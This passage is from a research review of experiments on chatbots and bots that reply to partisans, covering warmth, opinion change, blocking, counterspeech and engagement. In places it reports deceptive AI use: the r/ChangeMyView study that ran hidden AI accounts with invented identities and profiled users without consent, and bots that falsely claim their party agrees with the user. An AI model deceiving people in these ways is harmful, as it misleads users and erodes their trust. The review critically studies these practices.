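Still, people can prefer a bot to a person without wanting to talk to a bot. On a platform, Dana can read something else instead of choosing between talking to a Republican and contemplating her death.

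### Learning what the other side thinks

In another of the team's experiments, 500 people spent ten minutes learning from a bot what the other party thinks about environmental policy. Before and after, they guessed how a typical supporter of that party would answer six questions about buying green products, on a scale from 1 to 5. The team compared these guesses with real supporters' answers, and also asked the bots the same questions.

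| Party being judged | Real supporters' average | Other side's average guess before the chat | Bot's answers | Average individual error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.73 | 2.16 | 3.08 | 1.68, then 1.05 |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 3.96 | 4.58 | 0.70, then 0.54 |

The average Republican mildly favoured green products, but Democrats thought Republicans opposed them. The Republican bot was also a caricature, but a milder one than Democrats had in mind, so it still made their guesses more accurate. The Democratic bot was further from real Democrats than the average Republican guess was. Republicans still became a little more accurate, because their individual guesses, some too high and others too low, were further off than their average.

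A bot can correct people's beliefs about a party without belonging to it or being very accurate, as long as it is less wrong than they are. A well-informed user could learn something false from the same bot, which is a reason to check its answers against survey data before using it.

Warmth toward the other party rose by 5.1 points among Democrats and 3.5 among Republicans. Among Democrats, but not Republicans, the people whose beliefs improved most also tended to warm most, so better information can't be the whole explanation. Only 49% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans gave the other party a higher rating afterwards. This experiment had no control group, so some of the rise could come from people giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

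The experiment with the cats-and-dogs control, described earlier, is stronger evidence that the chats increased warmth. Lira Luttges and colleagues later had a language model score the conversations from four of their five experiments, including this one. In this experiment, the Republican bot scored no higher than the pets bot on friendliness and slightly lower on empathy, yet it left Democrats 12 points warmer toward Republicans. The clearest difference was that the Republican bot often contradicted stereotypes, for instance by supporting clean energy, although the researchers had only told it to answer as a Republican consumer.

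These results seem to conflict with Santoro and Broockman's finding that talking about politics with a human opponent did not make people significantly warmer. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest that people can take in a bot's points because they don't have to worry about being judged. But the participants' task may matter as much. In the cats-and-dogs experiment, they played policy researchers whose job was to understand Republicans. Santoro and Broockman's participants were praising their own party or criticising the other one, which is closer to Dana defending her comment about schools.

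### Choosing a real conversation afterwards

In the series' most useful experiment on engagement, 1,069 people first chatted for five minutes, either about immigration with a bot from the other party or about cats and dogs with a bot. They then chose between spending three minutes with a real supporter of the other party and spending three minutes writing about death, and had to do what they chose.

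After talking to the other party's bot, 67% chose the real conversation, compared with 61% after the chat about pets. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 12 percentage points. The increase was statistically significant among Republicans but not among Democrats, although the two parties' results did not differ significantly.

The choice meant giving something up, which makes it better evidence than a survey answer. But the two chats differed in more than their subject. For this experiment, the team had rewritten the political bot's instructions, telling it to be warm and funny, show curiosity about the user, and admit where its own side gets things wrong. The pets bot was told to debate, probing the user's argument and looking for points to dispute. The language model that scored the conversations rated the political bot as friendlier and more empathetic this time.

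Some of the six points may therefore come from having a pleasant chat rather than an argument, even one about a nonpolitical topic like cats. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare the results with those from an equally pleasant bot that speaks for the user's own party.

### When a partner's opinion doesn't fit the party

If bots reduce hostility by surprising people, an effect called expectation violation, then more surprising bots should reduce it more. Dana might learn something new about Republicans from one who defends public schools, but not from one who voices the usual Republican view.

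In real conversations, party and opinion usually go together, so it is hard to tell which one people are reacting to. A chatbot can be given any combination of the two. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans chose an issue that mattered to their vote and wrote a few sentences about it. GPT-4.1 then replied as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. It began by stating its party and whether it agreed, for example that it disagreed "from the viewpoint of many Republicans". Each chat could last up to four exchanges.

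The table compares each version with a bot from the user's own party that agreed with them. An asterisk marks statistically significant results. The first three result columns are in thermometer points, and the last two are in points on five-point scales.

| Bot | Gap between party ratings | Warmth toward other party | Warmth toward own party | Satisfaction with the chat | Willingness to talk again |
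|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.12* | +0.86 | −2.28* | −0.80* | −0.23* |
| Other party, agrees | −5.29* | +4.27* | −1.03* | −0.28* | −0.63* |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.02* | +2.28* | −0.74 | −0.71* | −0.82* |

The opponent who agreed reduced affective polarization the most, by about 11% of its starting level. Most of this reduction came from warmer feelings toward the other party, and it occurred among both Democrats and Republicans. The ally who disagreed reduced polarization mainly by cooling people's feelings toward their own party, and had a significant effect only among Democrats. None of the versions detectably changed people's opinions on the issue.

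Taken together, the two surprising bots reduced the gap by 2.7 points more than the two predictable ones. This supports expectation violation, although the researchers had not planned the comparison. The theory fits less well with the finding that the opponent who disagreed, which was predictable, reduced the gap about as much as the ally who disagreed, which was surprising. The researchers suspect that the bot's civility helped. Civility from an opponent may itself be surprising, but if any pleasant feature of a conversation counts as a violated expectation, the theory becomes hard to disprove.

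The opponent who disagreed is the version most like the bot that replies to Dana. After talking with it, users on average felt no warmer toward their own party and slightly warmer toward the other. This counts against the prediction that contradiction from the other side will drive people back to their own, at least in a private chat.

However, only 63% of people who talked to this bot thought it had mostly disagreed with them. It had instructions to stay respectful and to correct exaggerated ideas of how far apart the parties are, which may have softened its disagreement. Among those who noticed the disagreement, warmth toward the other party was only 0.7 points higher than among people who had talked to an agreeing ally, a difference that chance could easily explain. This comparison is no longer fully random, since people who notice disagreement may be more easily offended to begin with,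 but even in this group there was no sign that the disagreement reduced warmth.

The experiment also had no group that went without a conversation. Talking to the baseline bot, an ally who agrees, may make people more partisan. If so, the other bots would look helpful merely because they don't have that effect. The researchers chose this baseline because most political talk is between people who agree. That is reasonable for a platform where Dana mostly hears from other Democrats, but less so for a forum like r/news, where nearly half of first replies already come from opponents.

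### The trouble with an opponent who agrees

An AI reply from a Republican who agrees with Dana would make her feel warmer toward Republicans without contradicting her in front of her friends. But it would repeat her own opinion under a Republican label, so it would fail if the purpose is to expose her to arguments she doesn't usually hear.

It could also mislead Dana. In the experiment, the bot agreed with whatever participants wrote and claimed to speak for many members of its party. Afterwards, they placed the other party 11.3 points closer to themselves on a 100-point scale than people who had talked to an agreeing ally did. The study did not test whether this made their beliefs more accurate. If Dana writes that Republicans want to starve public schools, a bot that says many Republicans agree is reducing polarization by making up their agreement.

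Participants who talked to the agreeing opponent rated it, on average, below the midpoint for how accurately it represented its party. They also trusted AI less afterwards than people who had talked to an agreeing ally. The damage to trust might be greater on a platform, where Dana could ask a real Republican or other users could point out that the bot was wrong.

An honest version would need to look for real common ground. If surveys showed that many Republicans wanted higher pay for teachers, the bot could say so and then explain why they still favour school choice. That reply would be partly surprising and partly predictable, but its effect is uncertain because nobody in this experiment received one quite like it.

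### Do these chats make people want more contact?

The two sets of experiments seem to conflict on whether talking to the other party's bot makes people more willing to have another conversation, mostly because they made different comparisons. Lira Luttges and colleagues found that it made people more likely to choose a real conversation with someone from that party. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* reports that people who had talked to the other party's bot were less willing to talk again.

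One difference between the experiments is the control group. The increase is relative to people who had argued about pets, and the decrease is relative to people who had talked to an ally who agreed with them. Neither experiment measured willingness before the chat, so the decrease does not show that anyone became less willing.

The paper describes its question about future conversations in two ways, as willingness to talk with the group the bot represented and as willingness to discuss politics with others. The supplement's list of survey questions leaves it out, so its exact wording is unclear. If the question was about the bot's group, Democrats who talked to a "Republican" rated future talks with Republicans, while those who talked to a "Democrat" rated future talks with Democrats. Most people prefer talking to their own side, so the first group's ratings would have been lower even if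 the chat had no effect. The ratings of understanding in the Twitter experiment by Saveski and colleagues had the same problem.

The results fit the reading that some people were rating Republicans and others Democrats. People enjoyed the conversation more with the opponent who agreed than with the ally who disagreed, but they were less willing to talk again after the opponent. That would be odd if everybody was answering a question about people in general.

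A fairer test compares agreeing and disagreeing bots from the same party. When the bot came from the other party, willingness was about 0.19 points lower if it disagreed than if it agreed (0.82 minus 0.63). When the bot came from the person's own party, disagreement lowered willingness by 0.23 points. Disagreement therefore seems to lower willingness by roughly a fifth of a point on a five-point scale, whichever party the bot comes from. The remaining difference of about 0.6 points may be the preference for their own party that people arrived with.

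Dana could then fit both sets of results. Suppose her chance of choosing to talk to a Republican is 61% on an ordinary day and 67% after a friendly chat with a "Republican" bot, while her chance of choosing to talk to another Democrat is 85% (an invented figure). The bot has made her more open to Republicans, but she would still rather talk to Democrats.

If the question was about others in general, the result is more worrying, because it would mean that opposing bots leave people less interested in political talk of any kind than agreeable allied bots do. Either way, if a platform offered both kinds of bot, users would probably return to the one that agreed with them.

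During the chat itself, though, people wrote fuller replies to bots that disagreed and responded more closely to what those bots had written. DiGiuseppe and Robison also saw more arguing and less willingness after their warnings about ChatGPT's bias. A platform that counted only replies to the bot could mistake the arguing for growing interest.

### Arguing back

Dana would probably defend her comment if a bot disputed it. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested the effects of such an argument. They asked 469 Americans to imagine meeting an outspoken acquaintance at a party and to argue with a chatbot that played this person. Another 58 wrote essays alone. Some participants argued for their own view on an issue such as postal voting, and others had to argue against their own view.

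Right after the chat, people who had defended their own view had narrowed the gap between how they rated people who agreed and disagreed with them on the issue by 0.21 SD more than the devil's advocates had, and had moved further toward the other side's opinion. The researchers had expected devil's advocacy to work better, because people who have to make the other side's case may persuade themselves.

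Zhu and colleagues think the bot's arguments explain this. Someone who defends her own view has to read the bot's good case for the opposing one, while someone who plays devil's advocate reads a good case for what she already believes and may feel no need to reconsider.

The bot's manner mattered less than the team had expected. One version debated to win, and the other looked for common ground through discussion. Among participants defending their own views, the ratings gap shrank by 0.34 SD after debates and 0.27 SD after discussions, which is not a significant difference. The team had predicted that an aggressive debate would harden these participants' views. The gentler version did help participants who played devil's advocate.

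This is some of the best evidence that people can argue with an AI system without becoming more hostile. But participants knew they were playing a role, and they had no audience. The bot also played an acquaintance with an opinion, not a representative of the other party. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to contradiction without a party label or other party members watching, which are two of the most dangerous conditions according to social identity theory.

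The comparison with essays is less clear. People who argued for their own view changed their opinions more when they chatted with the bot than when they wrote alone (0.43 SD). Their feelings also changed more with the bot (0.33 SD), but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Across all the versions combined, the chats did not reduce hostility more than the essays did. Only 58 people wrote essays, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

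Support for democratic norms fell among people who defended their own view to the bot, compared with those who defended it in an essay (0.35 SD). Across the sample, 44% of answers on this measure were already at the maximum before the task, so the scale could detect a fall more easily than a rise. The result is still a reason not to assume that kinder feelings toward opponents increase support for democratic norms.

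Pay is a particular problem in this study because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, they can't tell how much effort people would make without it. They offered $24 an hour for what they described as collecting data to train AI, and fewer than 10% of eligible people on the recruitment site took part. Even with the pay, a third of participants did not come back for a second session two weeks later, and women and Republicans were more likely to drop out.

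### Disagreeing without being disagreeable

Hruschka and Appel (2026) varied the bot's manner more directly in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*. In two experiments, 1,035 Americans chatted with a bot they knew was an AI. For most of them, the bot argued against their most extreme political view, such as one on gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. A control group had a pleasant chat about something else.

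One version of the political bot was firm and direct. Another used two techniques that researchers developed for conversations between people. Conversational receptiveness means softening claims and acknowledging the other person's view before disagreeing with it. Active listening includes asking questions and restating the other person's point in one's own words.

Bots that argued against people's views made those views less extreme than the non-political chat did. Compared with the blunt bot, the one that listened also made people warmer toward those who disagreed with them, more aware of the limits of their own knowledge, and more willing to talk to opponents again, whether AI or human.

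This helps with the puzzle about willingness. Both political bots disagreed with the user, so the difference between them comes from how they disagreed. If disagreement makes people less willing to have further contact, a bot that listens could restore some of that willingness. This doesn't mean people would seek out such a bot or prefer it to an ally.

The finding is more encouraging than the Reddit evidence, in which the toxicity of a reply did not help predict what users did next. The two results are compatible because listening takes several turns, and the Reddit study followed people after a single reply. A bot that answers Dana once can acknowledge her concern about school budgets, but she has to write back before it can show that it has understood her response.

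### Changing opinions instead of feelings

Some AI partners speak for neither party and try only to make people's opinions more moderate. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested this approach in two experiments with 811 and 838 Americans, one of them about US support for Ukraine. The chatbot had a set of fact-checked arguments and instructions to move each person toward the middle of a seven-point scale. It would therefore argue the opposing case to people at either end and have no direction in which to move people already in the middle.

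The chatbot reduced polarization, and the effect was still there a month later. People paid to be persuasive did about as well, and so did a fixed text. But the chatbot did better on some measures of affective polarization, and participants enjoyed it more.

If a fixed text changes opinions as much as a conversation does, the arguments probably account for most of the change. Dana's views on school choice could then soften after she reads a bot's reply, even if she never answers it, and the change might not show up in the engagement figures. But the participants in these trials had agreed to read the text. On a platform, a conversation may have an advantage that did not appear in these trials, if it holds people's attention better.

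Persuasion does not always bring the parties closer. DeliberationBench, a test of how conversations with language models affect people's political views, found no decrease in partisan differences. The gap between parties can persist even when a chatbot changes many minds. If Democrats' support for a policy rises from 70 to 75 and Republicans' from 40 to 45, the gap is still 30 points. Walter's chatbot was explicitly meant to move people toward the middle, unlike an ordinary assistant.

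### How quickly the warmth fades

Two of the research teams measured people's feelings toward the parties again after the chats.

| Experiment and measure | Right after the chat | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues: Democrats' warmth toward Republicans | +9.75 points | +1.03 points after a week (not significant) |
| *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*: ratings gap, opponent who agreed | −5.29 points | −1.23 points after at least four weeks (not significant) |
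| The same experiment: ratings gap, opponent who disagreed | −3.02 points | −1.75 points after at least four weeks (not significant) |

The one-week result comes from 1,104 Democrats who chatted for five minutes with either a "Republican" bot or the pets bot. About 84% came back a week later. About a tenth of the initial difference in thermometer ratings remained, but a rank-based analysis, which suits such lopsided ratings better, found a small lasting effect.

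When Lira Luttges and colleagues combined these answers with a follow-up to the earlier cats-and-dogs experiment, the effect after a week was 0.12 SD overall and 0.26 SD in the more extreme half of the participants. The difference between more and less extreme partisans was not clearly significant, but it is consistent with the results from Brazil and counts against the idea that the most committed people will resist hardest.

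For engagement, the speed of this decline matters more than the size of the initial effect. If the extra warmth shrinks by the same proportion each day, a fall from 9.75 to 1.03 points in a week means that half of it disappears about every two days. Over the 30 days after a reply, the period that Xia and colleagues used on Reddit, Dana would then average about one point warmer toward Republicans than she would have been otherwise. If the chat leads her to visit a Republican community, she will probably do so within a few days.

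In the debate experiment by Zhu and colleagues, participants' warmer feelings toward their opponents had also disappeared by the second session, two weeks later. But that session covered a new issue, so participants were rating a different set of opponents. Their goodwill toward people who disagreed with them about one issue, such as postal voting, did not carry over to people who disagreed with them about another, such as the war in Ukraine, but it may have lasted toward the original group.

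What people learn about a group may outlast their feelings about it. A month later, people who had met a disagreeing ally still placed their own party 3.9 points further from themselves than people who had met an agreeing ally did. They seem to have remembered that their side is less uniform than they had thought. People who had met an agreeing opponent still tended to feel closer to the other party, but this difference narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The month-long effect that Walter found fits this pattern, since that chatbot was meant to change opinions.

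None of these experiments tested whether repeated chats, which a chatbot could offer every day, keep warmth toward the other party from fading. Zhu and colleagues repeated their task once. Among people who defended their own views, the general tendency to take others' perspective rose during the first session but not the second. The contact programmes in Lebanon and India suggest another risk, that people who have had a lot of contact may want less of it.

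### Giving people something else to do

In all of these chats, people had little to do except answer the bot. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, participants could leave after sending one reply, but they had no feed or friends' posts to read instead. Simulated social networks can offer more choice while still letting researchers control who sees what.

In one experiment of this kind, AI summaries improved people's comments but reduced engagement. A good counter-partisan reply could have the same effect. If the bot gives Dana a fair account of the school-choice debate, she may write one careful comment instead of five angry ones. That would probably please a moderator but might not please a platform that sells advertising.

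Another experiment gave users a personalized bot that they could follow or unfollow, so they could reject it without leaving the network. Someone in Sam's position might unfollow a Republican bot on the first day and keep posting among Democrats. In a paid chat, he would more likely finish the conversation and be counted as having talked to the other side.

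## AI and automated replies on real platforms

On a real platform, a user who dislikes a bot can ignore it or block it to stop its replies. Researchers have tested how people react to automated accounts mostly on Twitter (now X), among users who had not signed up for a study. None of these experiments both showed users an AI-written argument from the other party and recorded which party's spaces they posted in next, so each covers only part of Dana's situation.

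### Blocked before it can reply

Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues published two Twitter experiments in 2021. In one, they followed users from accounts that appeared to belong to Democrats or Republicans and recorded who followed back. Users from both parties were about three times as likely to follow back an account from their own party as one from the other.

Some of the same researchers later counted blocks as well, in *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*. Their bots stated a party in their profiles, or stayed neutral, and retweeted news to match. In one of the paper's two field experiments, the published differences and ratios imply roughly these rates:

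| Bot's party | Users who followed it back | Users who blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 17% | 2% |
| None | 12% | 2% |
| The other party | 4–5% | 9% |

The other party's bots therefore attracted about two blocks for every new follower. In the other field experiment, users were 12 times as likely to block the other party's bots as their own party's, but the rates were only about 6% and 0.5%, and most people did nothing.

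Democrats blocked opponents more readily than Republicans did. In the experiment with the 12-fold difference, Democrats were 26 times as likely to block a Republican bot as a Democratic one, while Republicans were about three times as likely to block a Democratic bot as a Republican one. When the researchers showed people similar profiles without posts, the parties did not clearly differ. Democrats were probably reacting partly to what the Republican bots shared, which included posts from Fox News and National Review. Dana might be more patient with a bot that cited her own school district's figures.

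A key reason people gave for blocking an account was not wanting to see anything it posted. If Dana blocks the Republican bot for that reason, her feed goes back to what it was. She may keep posting among Democrats as before, but the bot can no longer interest her in Republican communities.

A friendly introduction can make blocking more likely. In *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues, 2025), partisan bots replied publicly to people who had shared false political stories, with a link to a fact-check. Some of the bots had followed the user and liked three of their tweets the day before. When a bot from the other party had done this, 18% of its corrections never arrived, compared with 4% to 6% in the other groups. The researchers think many of these users had already blocked the bot.

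When the bots replied without following anyone first, there was no detectable difference in how often users engaged with corrections from political allies and opponents, for instance by answering them or deleting the original tweet. The margin of error was about 6 percentage points either way, so a modest difference is possible but a large one is unlikely.

When bots followed users before correcting them, engagement with bots from the users' own party rose by 6.6 points. Most of the increase came from people who resisted the correction. In a follow-up survey, people felt more obliged to respond to someone who followed them, whether or not the message was a correction. An operator who wants Dana to answer could have the bot follow Dana first, but this might produce mostly arguments, and an opposing-party bot might get blocked.

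### What people shared after a correction

In their other 2021 experiment, *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues looked beyond immediate replies to a bot and examined what 2,000 users who had shared false political news posted after a public correction. The users' later retweets came from lower-quality sources, were more partisan and contained more toxic language. The tweets they wrote themselves did not change significantly.

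Mosleh and colleagues suggest that a public correction turns people's attention from accuracy to social concerns. Retweeting takes a single tap, so a passing mood may affect it more than writing. The study is some of the best field evidence for hardening because the researchers measured behaviour and could test cause and effect. If Dana reacted the same way, she might share angrier Democratic posts after the bot contradicted her, even if her own comments stayed much the same.

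However, people's retweets can become more partisan without their in-party engagement increasing. For example, someone who used to retweet ten news stories a week could still retweet ten, but from more partisan outlets. The correction also told people that they had spread a falsehood, which is more embarrassing than hearing an opposing argument, such as the case for school choice.

It is also unclear how much the corrector's party mattered. The 2025 paper by Martel and colleagues appears to draw on the same experiment, since it too began with 2,000 users who had shared false political stories. Half of the bots in that paper supported the user's own party. If the two papers share their data, the more partisan retweets followed corrections from allies as well as opponents, and the average effect cannot be attributed to hearing from the other side. About three quarters of those users leaned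 conservative, so the results may be weak evidence about Democrats like Dana.

### How few people answer

The people in these correction experiments had been told they were wrong, which gave them a reason to respond. Bots that contradict nobody get far fewer answers. *Incentivizing News Consumption on Social Media Platforms Using Large Language Models* (Askari, Chhabra and colleagues, 2024) studied 28,457 American Twitter users who tweeted about sport, entertainment or lifestyle. The study randomly assigned each user either to a control group or to receive replies from one of 28 bots over two weeks in early 2023.

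The bots used GPT-2, an early language model, to write a short remark about the user's tweet. They added a link to a related section of a reliable, fairly balanced news outlet and encouraged the user to follow it. A baseball fan might get a comment about a pitcher and a link to the sports pages of the *Wall Street Journal*. The bots sent 28,211 replies, at most one per user per day, and users replied 241 times.

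People who received a reply followed about 0.7 more news accounts than the control group, on top of the 14 or so they already followed. That estimate is uncertain because Twitter's data on whom users followed were complete enough for only 11,254 people, and because the analysis compares users who actually got a reply with a control group reweighted to resemble them. When the team compared everyone as originally assigned, the difference was not significant. The replies did not detectably change how much people tweeted about politics, liked political posts or shared news.

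The limited effects came mainly from people who already tweeted about politics, and the bot's nudge may have strengthened that habit. By analogy, a counter-partisan bot would probably provoke Dana, who already argues about schools, more than it would engage a neighbour who never posts about politics.

During the two weeks, the control group posted 408,093 tweets and retweets, compared with 396,378 in the group assigned to male bots and 367,672 in the group assigned to female bots. Unwelcome bots could have put some people off posting, but the totals are weak evidence of this because the groups may have differed in size, and a few heavy users could account for the gap.

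People are even less likely to seek out a political chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested this with advertisements on Meta's platforms. Their first campaign, which invited people to talk to an AI and offered no payment, reached 14,523 accounts and led to 650 clicks, but only 55 people wrote anything to the chatbot.

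The team then offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw that ad, 248 opened the survey, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two. In 59% of the conversations, the user wrote nothing. The table compares these results with those of the news bots.

| Invitation | Number sent or people reached | Responses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad for a political chatbot, unpaid | 14,523 accounts | 55 people wrote something | 0.4% |
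| Ad for a political chatbot, $1 offered | 8,253 people | 102 people wrote something | 1.2% |
| News bot's reply to a tweet | 28,211 replies | 241 replies back | 0.9% |

With so few people taking part, even a large effect on participants would change few minds overall. In a survey experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. If the 55 people who answered the unpaid ad were just as persuadable, the campaign would have produced about three lasting changes of mind among 14,523 people. Chen and colleagues suspect that even this estimate is too high, because their paid survey participants seemed more willing to engage than the people who came from the ads.

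The same arithmetic applies to warmth toward the other party. In the earlier example, 10% of users had a real conversation with the bot, and a loss of one degree among the other 90% cancelled the gain among those users. If only 1% of users have a real conversation, a loss of about a tenth of a degree among the rest cancels the gain.

These rates are probably too low for Dana's case, because she would see the bot's reply without clicking on an ad, and it would contradict her. Martel and colleagues cite an observational study in which Twitter users ignored 73% of the corrections they got from other people, so about a quarter drew some response. A disputed political claim may get a similar response rate, but from people who want to argue, and they are not necessarily the people most likely to enjoy the exchange.

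Better models may not solve this problem. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven leading models shifted political attitudes more than standard campaign ads did, whereas the older models Chen and colleagues tested had only matched the ads. But the participants had agreed to take part. In *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, Hedrih (2026) adds that people in the experiments by Chen and colleagues knew the AI belonged to a scientific study, which may have made it seem neutral. A Republican bot in Dana's replies would not have the advantage of belonging to a study.

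However, people have become much more used to chatbots since those ads ran in early 2025, so more of them might now accept an invitation, particularly inside an app they already use. Responding to the ads also meant leaving what they were doing to discuss immigration with a stranger's chatbot, which is a lot to expect of someone browsing social media.

### Tailored replies to hate speech

The closest field test of AI-written disagreement concerns counterspeech, meaning replies that encourage people who post hate speech to reconsider. In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) ran an experiment on X with 2,664 users who had posted something hateful. An earlier experiment, *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (2023), also used a bot to answer harmful tweets, but Bär and colleagues note that it measured views and likes rather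 than the writers' later behaviour.

Bär and colleagues randomly assigned each user to receive one of four kinds of reply or none. Two kinds were generic messages prepared in advance. One appealed to empathy, and the other warned that hateful posts could damage the user's job prospects and relationships. For the other two, the language model Llama 3 wrote an appeal to empathy or a warning about the particular post. All the replies came from accounts that looked like they belonged to ordinary, politically neutral people. The team then tracked the users for two weeks.

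| Reply | Users who deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Generic appeal to empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| AI-written appeal to empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Generic warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| AI-written warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

These are simple averages. Once the team adjusted for users' earlier behaviour and other characteristics, the generic warning reduced hateful posts by 1.03 per user compared with no reply (*p* = 0.022). No other reply significantly reduced them. Users who got the AI-written warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who got the generic one (*p* = 0.032).

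Whether AI replies backfired depends on what they are compared with. After an AI-written warning, people posted about as much hate as they did after no reply, so the warning seems to have been useless rather than harmful. The AI-written appeal to empathy made people 2.9 points less likely to delete the original post than no reply did. The generic appeal had nearly the same effect (2.6 points, narrowly missing significance), so the appeal to empathy itself probably caused the drop, whoever wrote it. Posts also became more toxic after AI-written appeals than after generic ones, by an adjusted 2.8 points, but none of the replies changed toxicity significantly compared with no reply.

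All of these results are fragile. The study compared four replies with the control group on three outcomes, which makes 12 tests, and the comparisons between AI and generic replies add six more. With 18 tests, about one would fall below *p* = 0.05 by chance even if no reply had any effect, and the smallest *p*-value was 0.022. The difference between the AI-written and generic warnings was also no longer significant when the team allowed the replies' effects to differ for paying subscribers.

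If the difference is real, users may have recognised the tailored replies as machine-written and felt deceived, as Bär and colleagues suggest. But the messages also differed in content. A generic warning told people that employers might read their posts, without disputing anything in them, while an AI-written reply told each user what was wrong with that particular post, sometimes in front of an audience. Social identity theory gives more reason to expect defensiveness when a reply criticises the user's post, even if a person wrote it. To separate these explanations, researchers would also need to test tailored replies by people and generic replies by AI.

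This matters for Dana because a counter-partisan reply is tailored almost by definition. A generic message about respecting other views might annoy her less, but it would not make the Republican case for school choice.

Tailoring may still work when it draws on more than the post. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) compared replies that also took account of the user's profile, the conversation so far and the community's norms. But it measured the perceived quality of the replies, and Chen and colleagues cite research in which people's ratings of a message's effectiveness rarely correlated with its actual effect.

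Hate speech also differs from ordinary partisan comment. Bär and colleagues use the United Nations definition, which covers attacks or discriminatory language aimed at people because of aspects of their identity, such as religion, ethnicity or gender. Dana's claim that Republicans want to starve public schools criticises what a party does. It may be unfair, but such claims are normal in political argument. The boundary is not always clear. For example, one post in the experiment called Joe Biden a Nazi.

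Counterspeech and counter-partisan replies also have opposite aims. Counterspeech succeeds when someone stops posting a certain kind of message, whereas for people who worry about echo chambers, a counter-partisan reply succeeds when Dana keeps talking and talks more with Republicans. A warning about her future employers might silence her, which would be both a failure and a form of intimidation. In the experiment, someone who left X in disgust would have counted as no longer posting hate. The researchers also counted hateful posts only among each user's latest 100, so the results do not show whether any reply changed how much people posted overall.

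Finally, people who post slurs are probably harder to reach than the average partisan, so a reply that fails with them might do better with Dana. But the accounts in the experiment were neutral, while the one replying to Dana would speak for a party she opposes, which might make the reply less effective.

### What ordinary encounters with bots can show

Outside experiments, contact with bots may affect how people write more than how often they write. Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2024), in *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, compared Twitter users who had met bots in debates about climate protests with similar users who had not. Those who had met bots expressed more negative feelings afterwards but were no less active. This counts against the idea that bots drive people away, at least among committed activists. But users were not randomly assigned to meet bots,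 and bot-detection software misclassifies some accounts.

Grok is easier to identify, since everybody on X can see that it is an AI. Migliarini and colleagues found that its posts received nearly as many likes as people's posts in the same thread but far fewer replies. Across all threads, Grok averaged 38.8 likes per post, compared with 54.5 for people, but some threads are far more popular than others, and comparing posts within a thread removes most of that distortion. The researchers also left out each thread's opening post, because it usually gets much more attention than the posts below it.

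People's posts averaged 4.48 replies and Grok's averaged 2.55, but part of this gap may come from how people use Grok. Someone who tags Grok with a question normally gets at least one reply, from Grok itself, while Grok's answer may get none. If X counts Grok's answers as replies, this could explain up to half of the gap. People quoted Grok's posts at least as often as one another's, which suggests that some use its answers to make a point to their own followers.

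The likes are weak evidence that users would welcome a Republican bot, since Grok mostly posts when asked. If Dana asks it whether school-choice programmes raise test scores, she chooses when and what to ask, and she probably hopes it will take her side. Whichever side it takes, the likes may come from people who already agreed with that side.

Even if it counted likes and replies perfectly, the comparison would not show whether Dana visited a Republican community, posted more among Democrats or closed the app after Grok answered her. It also does not include a random group of people whom Grok answered uninvited. X could easily run a trial with such a group, but its recent policy on automated replies makes this unlikely.

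### The hidden accounts on r/ChangeMyView

In the Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView, users learned about the uninvited AI replies only afterwards. The researchers used 34 accounts, according to Jaidka and Ahmed, and told the community's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators informed members on 26 April.

Members and moderators objected to the hidden automation, the invented identities and the profiling of users without their consent. Reddit's chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. The researchers' draft paper disappeared from public view, and the study's lead investigator received a formal warning.

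People go to r/ChangeMyView to have their opinions challenged, so being contradicted can hardly explain the anger. Some had even awarded the bots a "delta", the community's sign that a comment has changed someone's mind. Users of a general news forum would have less goodwill toward a hidden bot. Dana has not asked anyone to change her view, so she could object to both the argument and the deception.

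The bots commented in 1,515 threads, nearly always just once per thread. Many of the people who were upset had probably never exchanged comments with a bot. The damage to trust can therefore extend far beyond the users who receive a reply, and an experiment that compares those users with everyone else on the platform would miss this wider damage.

It is harder to tell how large the damage was. Angry comments in the announcement thread are a poor measure, because the people who wrote them were still engaging and those who leave quietly don't comment. Measuring the damage would require comparing activity on r/ChangeMyView before and after 26 April with activity in similar communities. The deltas are similarly limited as evidence of benefit, since they show that some users conceded a point but not whether those users later spent more time with people who disagreed with them.

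### What platforms and laws allow

X has since moved against automated replies in general. In July 2026 it removed 42,000 chatbot accounts (The News International, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 2026). Nikita Bier, the company's head of product, wrote in a post that "using AI to programmatically engage with users without a human in the loop" went against its mission. X then posted live updates on the campaign for 24 hours (Montti, *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*, 2026).

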